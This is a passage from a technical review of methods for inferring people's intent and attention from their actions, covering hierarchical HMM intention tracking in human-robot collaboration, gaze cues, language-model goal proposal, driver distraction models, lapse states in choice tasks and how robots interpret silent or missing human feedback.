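Here x is the position of the wrist, x′ its next position, g the goal, d the distance the wrist has recently moved per step, and w random noise. The predictor assumes a hand moves straight to its goal at its current speed. A goal becomes more probable when the wrist's next position is close to the one predicted for that goal.

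For the upper level, the filter averages the likelihoods of the places below it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot gives coexistence a probability of 90 percent, and that a person working undisturbed is heading for pair 1 with probability 0.7 and for each other pair with probability 0.1. The next movement has likelihood 0.2 if the goal is pair 1, 0.1 if it is another pair, and 0.8 if it is the gripper. Its likelihood is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 under coexistence and 0.8 under cooperation. Ignoring the chance of a switch, this movement raises the probability of cooperation from 10 percent to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.153), or 34 percent. The filter then multiplies each place's probability within its parent by the parent's new probability.

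Five people did the task ten times with each of three systems. In one trial shown in the paper, the filter's top estimate was right 90.4 percent of the time at the lower level and 94.5 percent at the upper. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the trial's time was divided. If the person worked undisturbed for most of it, a system that always output "coexistence" would also score well.

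### Catching a wrong guess

A robot can mistake a hand passing near its gripper for a request for help and approach someone who doesn't want any. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, added a second intention tree to catch this mistake. When the first tree infers cooperation, the robot starts to approach and the second tree takes over. The second tree's upper level has two states, "normal" and "abnormal". If the hand keeps coming towards the gripper, the inference was probably right. If the hand heads for one of the fixed work areas for more than a second, the robot returns to its own work.

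Ten people used four systems six times each. Two of the systems had a single mode, either coexistence or cooperation.

| | Time per trial | Person's average force | Person's energy | Failed pairs per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence only | 103 s | none | none | 1.84 |
| Cooperation only | 64 s | 9.4 N | 31.8 J | 0 |
| One intention tree | 171 s | 1.3 N | 13.4 J | 0 |
| Two switching trees | 167 s | 1.0 N | 8.9 J | 0 |

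The tracking systems took the longest, partly because the robot moved at 30 percent of its full speed for safety. They still finished every assembly with little physical effort from the person. This is mainly evidence for a robot that can work in both modes, since neither single-mode system could. Comparing the two tracking systems is a cleaner test because they differ only in the verification tree. In trials with at least one wrong guess, people used 9.3 joules of energy with the verification tree and 20.5 without it.

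The counts of wrong guesses are more informative than the accuracy from a single trial. With two trees, the researchers recorded 0.86 abnormal approaches and 1.74 real recoveries per trial, so about a third of the robot's approaches were unwanted. Some of these happened because participants changed their minds, as when one reached for the robot and then saw that nothing had failed. In the one trial with published accuracies, the filter identified the task correctly 90.0 percent of the time and the mode 87.8 percent. Accuracy in this range can evidently coexist with frequent false alarms, because the moments that matter are a small share of the total.

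The persistence parameter is 0.99 at both levels, with 30 updates a second. Taken literally, this means that people switch between working alone and wanting help every 3.3 seconds on average, but participants needed fewer than two recoveries in nearly three minutes. The parameter is better understood as a setting for how quickly old evidence fades. To avoid reacting to every brief jump in the belief, the robot registers cooperation only after the probability has been above 0.9 for half a second, and work on a particular pair only after two seconds above 0.8. These delays limit how early the system can act, however good the filter is.

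### Shared subtasks

Each place in this tree belongs to only one upper-level intent, so a hand clearly reaching for the gripper shows whether the person wants to cooperate. Many tasks lack this structure. *Intention Estimation via Gaze for Robot Guidance in Hierarchical Tasks* (Shen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an apprentice cook peeling an onion. Two recipes call for an onion, so a chef watching can't tell which one the apprentice is following until the apprentice reaches for the steak or the pork.

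If peeling is equally likely under two recipes, a robot that is certain it sees peeling still learns nothing about which one the person is following, so tracking the hands more precisely would not help.

Higher-level intent can be easier to infer than the current action, though. In *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Intention Estimation of Teleoperation Manipulation in Assembly Tasks*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) had 13 people build six toys in virtual reality with a pair of simulated robot hands. The 202 recordings contain 21 kinds of action. A neural network that received the movements, gaze direction and object positions identified the current action with 95.4 percent accuracy and the toy with 98.3 percent. The toy was probably easier to identify because some actions occur with only some of the toys (building with blocks never involves a screw) and the positions of the pieces show what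 the person has already done.

Cai and colleagues also used an HMM to infer the toy from a network's estimates of the actions. This was 94.9 percent accurate, slightly worse than the 96.8 percent from a separate network for the toy. The hierarchical network did best. Unlike the separate networks, it uses its estimate of the toy to help identify the action, and its training favors toy and action estimates that are consistent with each other.

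### What gaze adds

People tend to look at things that matter to their task, including things they have not touched yet. Suppose an apprentice glances at the steak in 20 percent of seconds when following the steak recipe, and in 5 percent when following the pork recipe. A single glance at the steak raises the probability of the steak recipe from 50 to 80 percent while the apprentice is still peeling the onion.

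Shen and colleagues used gaze to decide when a virtual robot should give a hint, and whether the hint should concern the overall goal or a detail. For each level of the task, their system estimates whether the person has the right next step in mind. It sorts gaze by whether the person is looking at an object relevant to that level. This sorting may explain why gaze helped here, whereas adding gaze records to the clicks ruined Boussemart's predictions in the missile task.

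In the experiment, 21 people moved a virtual puppet through a series of poses. The system chose the hints for 11 of them, and a hidden human helper chose them for the other 10. Each person did two sessions, and the system or helper had access to their gaze in only one. Participants then watched a recording and judged whether each hint had come at the right time and addressed the right level.

With gaze, the system's hints were about as good as a human helper's. Without it, participants rated the system below the usual threshold for usability. This drop was partly due to the system's design, which counted movements as evidence only at the lowest level. The human helper had no such restriction, but their hints also got worse without gaze, mainly because they came too late. The helper had to wait for an obvious mistake before offering a hint about the overall pose. Gaze therefore improved the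 timing of hints more than the choice of hint. The study measured the quality of the hints but not how often the inferred intent was right.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, report how quickly a filter can assign a high probability to one target. Twenty people used a games controller to steer a robot arm towards objects in a box, with six possible targets. The filter multiplies each object's previous probability by the likelihoods of the steering and the gaze. It counts gaze only when the eyes have been steady for at least a tenth of a second, because people see little while their eyes are jumping. On average, one object reached 90 percent probability after 2.6 seconds, and picking up an object took 4.4 seconds.

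The 90 percent is the filter's own confidence, and the paper does not report how often the filter favoured the wrong object. Genua and colleagues have not yet compared the filter with a version that uses steering alone, so the result doesn't show how much gaze contributed. The filter treats steering and gaze as independent evidence, so if people look where they steer, its confidence rises too soon.

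### Goals that nobody listed in advance

All of these systems choose from a list of goals that a designer wrote. If the person wants something else, the filter still divides all the probability among the listed goals and may assign most of it to one of them.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. The system first calls the model to list things a person might do in the scene, such as pouring pasta into a pan. It then calls the model again to pick one based on the operator's recent movements. It runs several copies of this second call and offers help only if enough of them agree, and the operator then has to confirm. Longer histories of the operator's movements made the inference more accurate, up to about 100 control steps.

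Thirteen people used the system, Casper, to do three household tasks with a mobile robot. They succeeded in 88.9 percent of attempts, compared with 76.4 percent under manual control and 45.0 percent when a Bayesian filter chose the target object. In one case, the filter inferred that the operator wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan.

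This result counts more against that filter's likelihood function, which considered only distance, than against Bayesian filtering itself. A filter with a low prior probability for pouring pasta into sweetener would have needed much stronger evidence to make the same mistake.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, combine the two approaches in a particle filter, a method that represents the belief by a set of weighted guesses. A large language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals, and a goal it proposes more often gets a higher starting weight. The operator's joystick movements then update the weights:

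P(movement | goal) ∝ exp[β · (cos θ + 1)]

Here θ is the angle between the operator's movement and the one the robot would make for that goal, and β sets how fast the weights change. With β = 1, a movement in exactly the robot's direction is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as one in the opposite direction. Each goal's weight is capped at 0.95, which serves much the same purpose as allowing for a change of mind in an HMM. If the operator's movement points away from what every goal would require, the robot stops helping and the language model proposes new goals.

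The system keeps collecting proposed goals until the estimated chance that the next one would be new falls to 5 percent. For instance, it could stop at 40 proposals if only two goals had come up exactly once. But this estimate measures only how much the list covers of what the language model would propose. If the model would never propose what the person wants, the estimate can't show that this goal is missing.

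In a study with 12 people, this filter inferred the goal more accurately than Casper on familiar tasks. Participants complained that Casper kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. The comparison may understate what Casper can do, because it ran on a different language model than in its own study.

*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) infers intent without a list of goals or a language model. The system finds objects in a camera image that the gripper could grasp, then raises or lowers the probability of each as the arm moves. The researchers replayed recordings of one operator making 20 grasps of objects including tea bags, medicine packs and a water container. The right object was always among the candidates. On average, the system settled on it as the most likely target 3.7 seconds after tracking began, and 49.6 seconds before the operator tried to grasp it.

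That lead is so long partly because the operator, who could see the scene only through cameras, needed almost a minute per grasp. The 3.7 seconds also exclude the 4.9 seconds needed to analyse the image. In three of the 20 cases, the system picked the right object at time zero, so the ranking must have come from the scene rather than the operator's approach. Similar objects close together were the hardest. For one tea bag, the system's first choice was right for only 67 percent of the remaining time.

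### Reading intent from video

Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, trained a vision-language model, VIM, to describe an operator's intent in words. VIM takes a few video frames and a list of completed actions, and outputs the current action, such as "pick up the apple", and the mission it serves, such as "put the apple on the plate". It has no list of goals and no separate emission model.

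The data are 6,600 robot recordings from eleven sources. Language models derived most of the labels from each recording's instruction and images, and people checked about half the recordings. The researchers compared VIM's descriptions with the labels on 550 recordings kept out of training, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical sentences. VIM scored 0.83 for actions and 0.82 for missions, while the best of six other models scored 0.58 and 0.56. When neither label had occurred in training, VIM's scores fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

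Similarity is a lenient measure, because "put the apple on the plate" and "put the banana on the plate" are similar sentences but different intents. A stricter test ranked all 539 mission labels by how close they were to VIM's answer. In 79 percent of cases, the correct label was among the ten closest.

VIM's mission score was already 0.78 at the start of an action, when VIM had only a still image and the list of completed actions, and it rose to just 0.85 by the end. Most of what VIM infers therefore comes from the scene and from what people usually do in such scenes. This makes early predictions possible, but VIM is likely to predict the usual goal even when the operator has an unusual one.

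Relying on images also reduces accuracy. In Cai and colleagues' study, the error rate for actions was 4.6 percent with measured movements and gaze, and 13.8 percent with only video from the operator's viewpoint.

### Gains and losses against an HMM

| | Candidate goals | Measure of confidence | What it needs for a new task | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Intention Tracking | Designer's list | Belief | Goal positions and a few hand-set numbers | 30 updates a second |
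| Casper | Proposed by a vision-language model | Agreement between repeated calls | A skill for each kind of action | Runs in the background |
| Language model with particle filter | Proposed by a language model | Belief, capped at 95 percent | Nothing at first; it learns skills from corrections | Weights change at every step, goals less often |
| GUIDER | Graspable objects in the image | Belief | Some tuning to the scene | 4.9 seconds for the image, then under a millisecond per update |
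| VIM | Any description in words | None | Nothing, but it was trained on 5,500 labelled recordings | 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per answer |

The main advantage of the newer methods is that they can propose goals no designer thought of, but they are less transparent than an HMM. When Huang and colleagues found that their model's belief changed too readily, they traced the problem to the likelihood and loosened it. An engineer whose vision-language model keeps choosing the wrong object has no such component to inspect and can only change the prompt or the training data. VIM's answer is at least easy to read, so an operator can reject it before the robot acts.

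Confidence is harder to compare. A system's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the predictions it rates 90 percent likely are right nine times out of ten. A filter always produces probabilities, but they are calibrated only if its assumptions are roughly true. One assumption is that successive observations are independent, and wrist positions a thirtieth of a second apart are far from independent. Agreement between Casper's repeated calls doesn't guarantee calibration either, because the same model given the same images can make the same mistake each time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that VIM has no calibrated confidence.

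The published tests of Hierarchical Intention Tracking, GUIDER, and Genua and colleagues' filter do not measure calibration, and some are too small to do so. If a system made 20 predictions at 90 percent confidence and got 16 right, the result would fit either good calibration or a true accuracy of 80 percent.

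## Can attention be inferred from actions, and is the inferred state really attention?

An observer can eventually check a guess about someone's intent, because the person picks up one object and leaves the others. Attention rarely produces such a clear outcome. Inattention shows up in a person's actions mainly as late, erratic, or missing corrections, each of which can have other causes.

### Why easy stretches reveal so little

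A supervisor's silence, meaning that they don't steer, is strong evidence of distraction only if an attentive person would probably have acted. Suppose the delivery robot is driving down a straight corridor, where an attentive supervisor steers in 2 percent of seconds and a distracted one in 1 percent. If the robot starts with a 50 percent probability that the supervisor is attentive and assumes that their state doesn't change, 30 seconds of silence lower that probability only to 42 percent. Now suppose the robot turns towards the wrong shelf, and the chance of staying silent for one second is 20 percent for an attentive supervisor and 80 percent for a distracted one. A single second of silence then lowers the probability from 50 percent to 20 percent.

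The same is true on the road. At 100 km/h, a car pointing 0.1 degrees off the direction of its lane drifts about 10 centimetres in two seconds. A driver watching the road may not bother to correct this, and a driver reading a message can't, so their steering looks the same. If the car points a full degree off, it drifts about a metre, which only the distracted driver lets happen.

DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*, note that most ordinary trips do not reveal differences between drivers. They simulated drivers who switch between attentive and distracted states and who may accept or ignore an alert from the car. Their method pools several drives by the same driver, because patterns hidden by noise at any one moment can become visible over many moments. The method infers a trait, such as being easily distracted. Knowing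 this trait can give the car a better starting estimate of the driver's attention, but the car still has to work out whether the driver is distracted now.

### Driving while looking away

A driver who glances at the radio on an empty, straight road may be in no danger, and drivers would soon switch off warnings that came with every such glance. In *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016) therefore set out to predict where the car would go and when the driver would look back at the road, instead of only labelling the driver as distracted.

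Their model is a POMDP in which the driver, not the machine, acts on a belief. While looking at the road, the driver knows the car's position and heading exactly. While looking away, the driver can feel only the angle of the steering wheel, so their uncertainty about position and heading grows. At each step, the driver chooses how to steer and whether to switch their gaze, and receives the reward

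r = −θ₁y² − θ₂ẏ² − θ₃α² − θ₄α̇² + θ₅ · [looking away] − θ₆ · [switching gaze]

Here y is the distance from the centre of the lane, α is the steering angle, and a dot marks a rate of change. Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first four terms reward smooth driving in the middle of the lane. The fifth rewards working on the other task, and the last penalizes eye movements.

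Inverse optimal control infers the weights θ from recorded driving. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes a policy that favours high-reward actions without always choosing the best one, and simulates it. It then adjusts the weights until the simulated driver strays from the centre, turns the wheel and looks away as much as the real drivers did.

Seven people drove on a public highway at four speeds from 80 to 110 km/h. Adaptive cruise control held the speed, so they could not compensate for looking away by slowing down. In some periods they only drove. In others they also read random 1s and 2s from a display and typed them on a number pad, while an eye tracker recorded whether they were looking at the road. After excluding lane changes and other disturbances, the researchers had 136 recordings of about 50 seconds each.

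The researchers compared their model with a baseline that combined established models of steering and gaze. Over five seconds, their model's median error in lane position was about 13 centimetres, and the baseline's was 22. When they fitted both models at 80 km/h and tested them at 110, their model's error was 12 centimetres and the baseline's was 29. This supports their argument that a driver's preferences carry over to new conditions better than a direct description of the driver's responses. Their model also predicted the lengths of off-road glances better than the baseline did.

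In *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching* (2016), the same team (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues) compared inverse optimal control with a regression that copied the drivers' responses directly. On 1,452 five-second snippets of the same data, the error was 12 centimetres for inverse optimal control and 31 centimetres for the regression. They also tested the method on simulated drivers whose true weights they had set themselves. With 1,024 simulated drives, the estimated weights were still off by about 20 percent on average, even though the search had started from the true values. A model can therefore predict driving well even when its estimate of how much a driver values the other task is imprecise.

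These experiments show that knowing where a driver is looking helps to predict what the car will do. An eye tracker supplied the gaze data, so the experiments do not show that steering reveals where the driver is looking. Bayes' rule could in principle reverse the model to infer gaze from steering, since failing to correct a drift suggests that the driver is looking elsewhere. But the 10-centimetre drift in the earlier example is smaller than the model's typical error. The same seven drivers also appeared in both the training and the test data, so the results give little evidence of how well the model would work for other drivers.

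Gaze is itself an incomplete measure of attention. A driver can look at the road while absorbed in a conversation, or notice the edge of the lane in peripheral vision while reading the speedometer. The model covers neither case, although Schmitt and colleagues plan to add peripheral vision.

### Engaged and lapse states in choice tasks

Psychologists face a similar problem when someone makes a strange choice in a long, repetitive experiment. Zoe Ashwood and colleagues argued in 2022 that mice alternate between strategies when they make simple perceptual decisions. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (Guo, Zeng and Wang, 2024) describes the model behind this claim. In the "engaged" state, the animal's choice depends on the stimulus, while in the "lapse" state, it ignores the stimulus and picks each option with a fixed probability. The model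 uses an HMM to represent the switches between states.

Guo and colleagues applied the idea to 168 people with depression and 40 without. In each trial, participants saw a cartoon face and had to judge whether its mouth was short or slightly longer. A block of 100 trials offered 40 rewards for correct answers, 30 of them for short mouths. In the engaged state, a participant learns the value Q of giving each answer to each face:

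Q ← Q + β(r − Q)

where r is the reward received and β is the learning rate. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(ρQ), where ρ is the person's sensitivity to reward. In the lapse state, the person picks either answer with probability 0.5. The researchers fitted the model by EM, using only the choices and rewards.

A single choice gives little evidence of whether a participant is engaged. Suppose an engaged participant is right 80 percent of the time and a lapsing one 50 percent, and the model starts with a 95 percent probability that the participant is engaged. Ignoring switches between the two states, one error lowers this probability to 88 percent, and three errors in a row lower it only to 55 percent. The model can detect long lapses but will usually miss lapses of one or two trials.

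In earlier models without switching, people with depression appeared less sensitive to reward. When the lapse state was included, this difference was no longer significant. Instead, the depressed group was engaged less often in the last quarter of the block. This would change the explanation of depressed people's choices, so it matters what the lapse state represents.

Depressed participants were right 80.9 percent of the time when engaged and 48.4 percent when lapsing, but this difference is nearly circular as evidence, because the model defines a lapse as guessing. Response times are better evidence, since the model was fitted without them. Participants took longer to answer when engaged, which suggests that the two states differ in more than the choices used to define them.

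The engagement scores also agreed with clinicians' ratings of how much difficulty each patient had concentrating. The association was statistically significant in the first three quarters of the block but not in the last. This is the most direct evidence for interpreting the state as attention. But it compares different patients, so it can't show that the model correctly identifies when one person is attentive during a session.

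Brain scans from a separate emotional task gave weaker support. Guo and colleagues tested many measures and found five associated with engagement. All five measured how much brain activity varied, not its average level, and people whose activity varied more had lower engagement scores. Like the clinicians' ratings, this result compares different people, not the same person at different moments.

### Adding response times to the model

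Response times should help to identify a person's state if they differ between the states. Bian, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, fitted choices and response times together for 153 depressed and 31 healthy participants from the same study. They used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that changes until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. In the engaged state, the total drifts towards the answer with the higher learned value. In the lapse state, there is no drift, so the two answers are equally likely.

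In simulations where people switched between the states, a model fitted to choices alone identified the correct state in about 80 percent of trials. A model that assumed everyone was always engaged was right in about 65 percent. The combined model did better than both, although the simulated people followed the combined model's rules.

With this improvement, response times can no longer serve as an independent check, and they also change what the lapse state means. The fitted distance between the boundaries is 1.34 in the engaged state and 0.54 in the lapse state. Without drift, the average time to reach a boundary from the midpoint is one quarter of the square of this distance, or 0.07 seconds in a lapse. Adding the fitted 0.14 seconds for seeing the face and pressing the button gives about 0.21 seconds, which is hardly long enough to judge the length of a mouth.

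The lapse state therefore represents very fast guessing, whereas a distracted driver or supervisor typically responds late or not at all. If a participant's mind wandered and they answered after 1.2 seconds, the fitted model would almost certainly classify that trial as engaged. A robot that used this model to detect distraction would be checking for fast guesses when it should be checking for late or missing responses.

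The two models also imply different lapse lengths. The table shows the chance that a lapsing person is engaged again on the next trial and the resulting average lapse length.

| Model | Group | Chance of re-engaging | Average lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, choices only | Depressed | 2.8% | 36 trials |
| Guo and colleagues, choices only | Healthy | 1.3% | 77 trials |
| Bian and colleagues, choices and times | Depressed | 11.0% | 9 trials |
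| Bian and colleagues, choices and times | Healthy | 21.0% | 5 trials |

A lapse of 36 trials is more than a third of the block and looks more like giving up than a moment's inattention. The disagreement may be partly noise, since the combined model's estimates are very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval for the chance that healthy participants re-engage runs from 0.04 percent to 99 percent. Still, two models that both have a "lapse" state may describe different behaviour.

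The results hardest to reconcile with calling the inferred state attention come from the flanker task, in which people respond to a central target and ignore distracting symbols around it. Participants with higher engagement scores were less accurate (a correlation of −0.457) and slower (0.353). Bian and colleagues suggest that pursuing rewards and resisting distraction may be different processes. They also mention a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but that would make slower participants more accurate. Alternatively, the score may partly measure general slowness, because the model tends to classify slow answers as engaged.

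Engagement scores and engaged response times both correlated with several measures of connectivity between brain regions at rest. Response times during lapses did not correlate with any brain measure, which the researchers take as evidence that the association is specific to the engaged state. But the fitted probabilities imply that depressed participants lapsed on only about seven of the 100 trials on average, and that over 40 percent never lapsed. Averages based on so few trials are noisy, so a real correlation could easily have gone undetected.

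### Operators in a control room

A control room is closer to the delivery robot's situation, because the operator mostly watches and acts only when something goes wrong. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people, mostly students without relevant expertise, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each participant dealt with three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. The third set off a flood of alarms. Participants couldn't repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor's temperature under control while a field operator worked on it.

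The researchers fitted a three-state HMM to the plant's measurements, the alarms and the participants' actions, such as opening a procedure or taking manual control. They interpreted one state as a sign that the participant would fail, for example by letting the reactor overheat. In the alarm flood, the model predicted failure with 95.8 percent accuracy, and in the examples shown, the prediction came well before the failure.

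This accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't describe a test on participants left out of the fitting, and because how informative the figure is depends on how many people failed.

The larger problem is that the data include the state of the plant. When a reactor's temperature is climbing, overheating becomes more likely even if the operator is paying attention. A model could therefore predict failure from the temperature alone, without using any information about the operator. The researchers could test this by fitting one model to the plant data alone and another to the full log, then comparing their predictions for new participants.

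Abbas and colleagues also recorded eye movements, pulse and skin conductance but did not compare these with the hidden states. They say interpreting the states will require such data. For now, their result supports the label "likely to fail" better than "inattentive" or "overloaded".

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Several causes can produce the same fitted state, and researchers have given it different names. In *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) call the hidden states of a three-state version of Ashwood's model "attentive states". Ashwood's team called them strategies. Guo and colleagues cite other researchers who treat "lapses" as exploration, in which an animal tries options at random to learn about them and may be paying close attention.

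A change of strategy can look like a lapse. Suppose a participant in the mouth-length task decides to press "short" every time. They are right on half the trials and can still collect up to 30 of the 40 rewards. If engaged participants are right 80 percent of the time, this participant's choices on one short and one long mouth have probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the engaged state and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the lapse state. After ten such pairs, or 20 trials, the choices are about 87 times as likely under the lapse state, although the participant has followed a plan throughout. They may also answer quickly because they no longer need to examine the mouth, and their speed would seem to confirm the lapse.

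People who deliberately trust a system can take as few actions as people who are distracted. In the control-room study, about half of the participants had a panel that recommended actions. These participants opened fewer plant diagrams than the others, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the recommendations than at the written procedures. A model that inferred attention from the number of diagrams opened might have classified them as inattentive, even though many were watching a different part of the screen.

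Fatigue can explain a decline towards the end of a session, like the one in the depressed group. An operator may also be watching closely but doing nothing because they are confused, which is plausible for students facing a flood of alarms in an unfamiliar plant.

### What would justify the name?

The most direct test is to compare the inferred state with a simultaneous measure of attention that the model has not used. This could be gaze, or people's answers when they are interrupted at random and asked whether they were watching. None of the studies above has made this comparison. If the test uses questions, a fair version would estimate the state only from actions before each question, because the question could influence later ones.

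A good measure for such a test is whether the model gives a lower probability of watching when a person reports being distracted than when the same person reports watching. Comparing each person with themselves keeps the model from scoring well merely by identifying people who rarely intervene. Overall agreement would be a poorer measure, because a model that always outputs "watching" would score well whenever distraction is rare. Since distraction may be rare, it helps to place extra probes at moments when the model gives a low probability of watching.

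Manipulating distraction would provide stronger evidence, because it can show that distraction causes the inferred state to change. The highway data from Schmitt and colleagues would be well suited to this test. A researcher could fit a two-state HMM to steering and lane position alone, then check whether one state appears mainly while the driver is typing numbers. The eye-tracking data would show whether that state also changes with individual glances.

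The experiment should also manipulate something other than attention. For example, the delivery robot could become visibly more reliable halfway through a session, so that supervisors have less reason to intervene. If the "distracted" state then becomes as common as it does when supervisors have a second task, it probably measures how rarely people intervene. Eye tracking would help rule out that supervisors had actually stopped watching.

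The inferred state should also be useful for people whose data were not used to fit the model. Guo and colleagues partly met this requirement. They repeatedly left out a fifth of the participants, and the model with switching predicted those people's choices better than the model without it. This supports the claim that behaviour switches between two patterns, but the result could be the same if the second pattern reflected fatigue or a change of strategy. Testing whether the state is attention would also require checking whether the model predicts gaze or probe answers in new people.

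How much of this testing a designer needs depends on how the robot will use the estimate. If it sounds a chime to get the supervisor's attention, the reason the supervisor isn't intervening matters, because a chime won't help someone who is confused and will annoy someone who is watching and satisfied. If the robot only slows down before a step it can't undo, the reason matters much less, and it's enough to call the state "unlikely to intervene".

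## What does feedback tell an agent when the person may not be watching?

Suppose the delivery robot turns into an aisle and its supervisor doesn't press the "bad" button. A supervisor who saw the turn would press it after 80 percent of wrong turns and, by mistake, after 5 percent of right ones. A supervisor who missed the turn presses nothing. If v is the probability that they saw it, then

P(no correction | right turn) = 1 − 0.05v

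P(no correction | wrong turn) = 1 − 0.8v

The table starts from a 50 percent belief that the turn was right.

| Probability that the supervisor saw the turn | Belief that the turn was right, after no correction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 0% | 50% |

A correction, by contrast, is equally strong evidence whatever the value of v. Only someone who saw the turn can correct it, so a correction is 0.8v ÷ 0.05v = 16 times as likely after a wrong turn as after a right one, and it lowers the belief that the turn was right to 6 percent.

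A robot that discounts each silence separately for the chance that nobody was watching will become overconfident if the supervisor's attention persists across trips, so it needs to track attention over time. Suppose the robot makes the same turn on ten trips without a correction, and the probability v that the supervisor is watching starts at 50 percent. If attention is independent from trip to trip, the belief that the turn is right rises to 99 percent. If the supervisor is instead either watching on all ten trips or absent from all of them, the belief is 62 percent, the same as after one trip. In that case, the ten silences are mainly evidence that the supervisor is absent, and the probability that the supervisor is watching falls to 23 percent.

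### Exploring only under supervision

A robot can also avoid interpreting silence at all. Policy shaping is a way of adding human feedback to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It treats each press of "good" or "bad" as a judgement of one action that is correct with probability C. If δ is the number of "good" presses minus the number of "bad" ones for an action, then

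P(action is good) = C^δ ÷ (C^δ + (1 − C)^δ)

With C = 0.9, one "good" gives a 90 percent probability that the action is right, and two give 99 percent. Silence leaves δ unchanged, so an absent supervisor can't mislead the robot, but the robot also learns nothing from the silence of someone who is watching. The robot chooses an action by multiplying the probability from feedback by the one from its own trial and error.

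Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, kept this likelihood but changed how the robot uses the supervisor's attention. While someone is watching, the robot spends about half its moves on actions that person has not yet seen, and otherwise favours approved ones. When nobody is watching, it keeps to approved actions wherever it has any. They give the example of a robot putting away dishes, which should not experiment with the glasses when nobody is in the kitchen.

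They tested the method on a simulated robot pushing a cup to a spot at the edge of a table, where a wrong push has serious consequences. A simulated teacher responded to 90 percent of actions when attentive and none when inattentive. Total reward during learning was 44 percent higher than with ordinary policy shaping when the teacher watched 20 of 100 episodes, 26 percent higher when it watched 50, and 6 percent higher when it watched all of them.

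The test with people was inconclusive. Fourteen participants supervised a real robot arm, and the researchers excluded four because of robot or human error. Participants gave feedback for ten episodes, sat behind a curtain for five, returned for four and left for the last. The methods did not differ significantly over those 20 episodes (p = 0.79) or after the researchers continued each robot's learning in simulation (p = 0.085). The robot didn't have to infer whether anyone was watching, because the schedule was fixed in advance.

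### When silence is a habit

Some people praise good actions and ignore bad ones, so their silence suggests a mistake. Others speak up only when something goes wrong, so their silence suggests approval. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) called these habits training strategies and built algorithms that take them into account.

The idea needs three numbers: the probability μ₊ that a trainer stays silent after an action they consider right, the probability μ₋ that they stay silent after one they consider wrong, and the probability ε that they misjudge the action. Then

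P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = (1 − ε)μ₋ + εμ₊

A trainer who praises 90 percent of the actions they like and criticises only 20 percent of those they dislike has μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.8. With ε = 0.1, silence has probability 0.17 after a right action and 0.73 after a wrong one, so one silence raises the probability that the action was wrong from 50 to 81 percent. If the trainer instead praises 20 percent of the actions they like and criticises 90 percent of those they dislike, silence lowers that probability from 50 to 19 percent.

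An agent rarely knows a new trainer's strategy, so one of the algorithms, I-SABL, treats it as a hidden variable and uses EM to infer it from the trainer's feedback so far. In online user studies, Loftin and colleagues found that trainers used different strategies, and that their algorithms needed less feedback to learn than algorithms that treat it as a numerical reward.

The strategy model has no separate variable for attention. If the trainer in the example sees only half of the agent's actions, the fitted probability of silence rises to about 0.59 after right actions and 0.87 after wrong ones. These averages are correct, but they lead the agent to treat every silence as weak evidence of a mistake, with a probability of 60 percent. The agent then gives silence too little weight while the trainer is watching and too much after they have left. It can't tell a reticent trainer from an absent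 one using feedback totals alone, which is an instance of the identifiability problem discussed earlier.

### Feedback on actions that are nearly right

I-SABL also assumes that a trainer praises only the best action, apart from errors. That is unrealistic when the choices lie on a scale, such as the brightness of a lamp, where people may be happy with several neighbouring settings. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, make praise fade gradually with distance from the preferred action. For an action a and a preferred action λ, let

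k = exp[−(a − λ)² ÷ 2σ²]

P(praise) = μ₊k

P(criticism) = μ₋[1 − (1 − ε)k]

P(silence) = 1 − P(praise) − P(criticism)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the highest probabilities of praise and criticism, σ sets how tolerant the person is, and ε is a small constant that keeps criticism possible even for the preferred action. If μ₊ = 0.8, μ₋ = 0.6, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the probability of silence is 19 percent at the preferred setting, 28 percent one step away and 37 percent two steps away. For someone more inclined to criticise than to praise, silence would become less likely further from the preferred setting.

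The fitting method alternates between two steps. An EM step averages over possible values of μ₊ and μ₋ to find the preferred action in each situation. A second step adjusts σ so that the predicted feedback better matches the feedback received.

In one experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. The method needed fewer steps than I-SABL or a standard method that scores silence as zero, and it came closer than either to the best behaviour. In another, 40 students taught a lamp their preferred brightness for reading, watching videos and talking.

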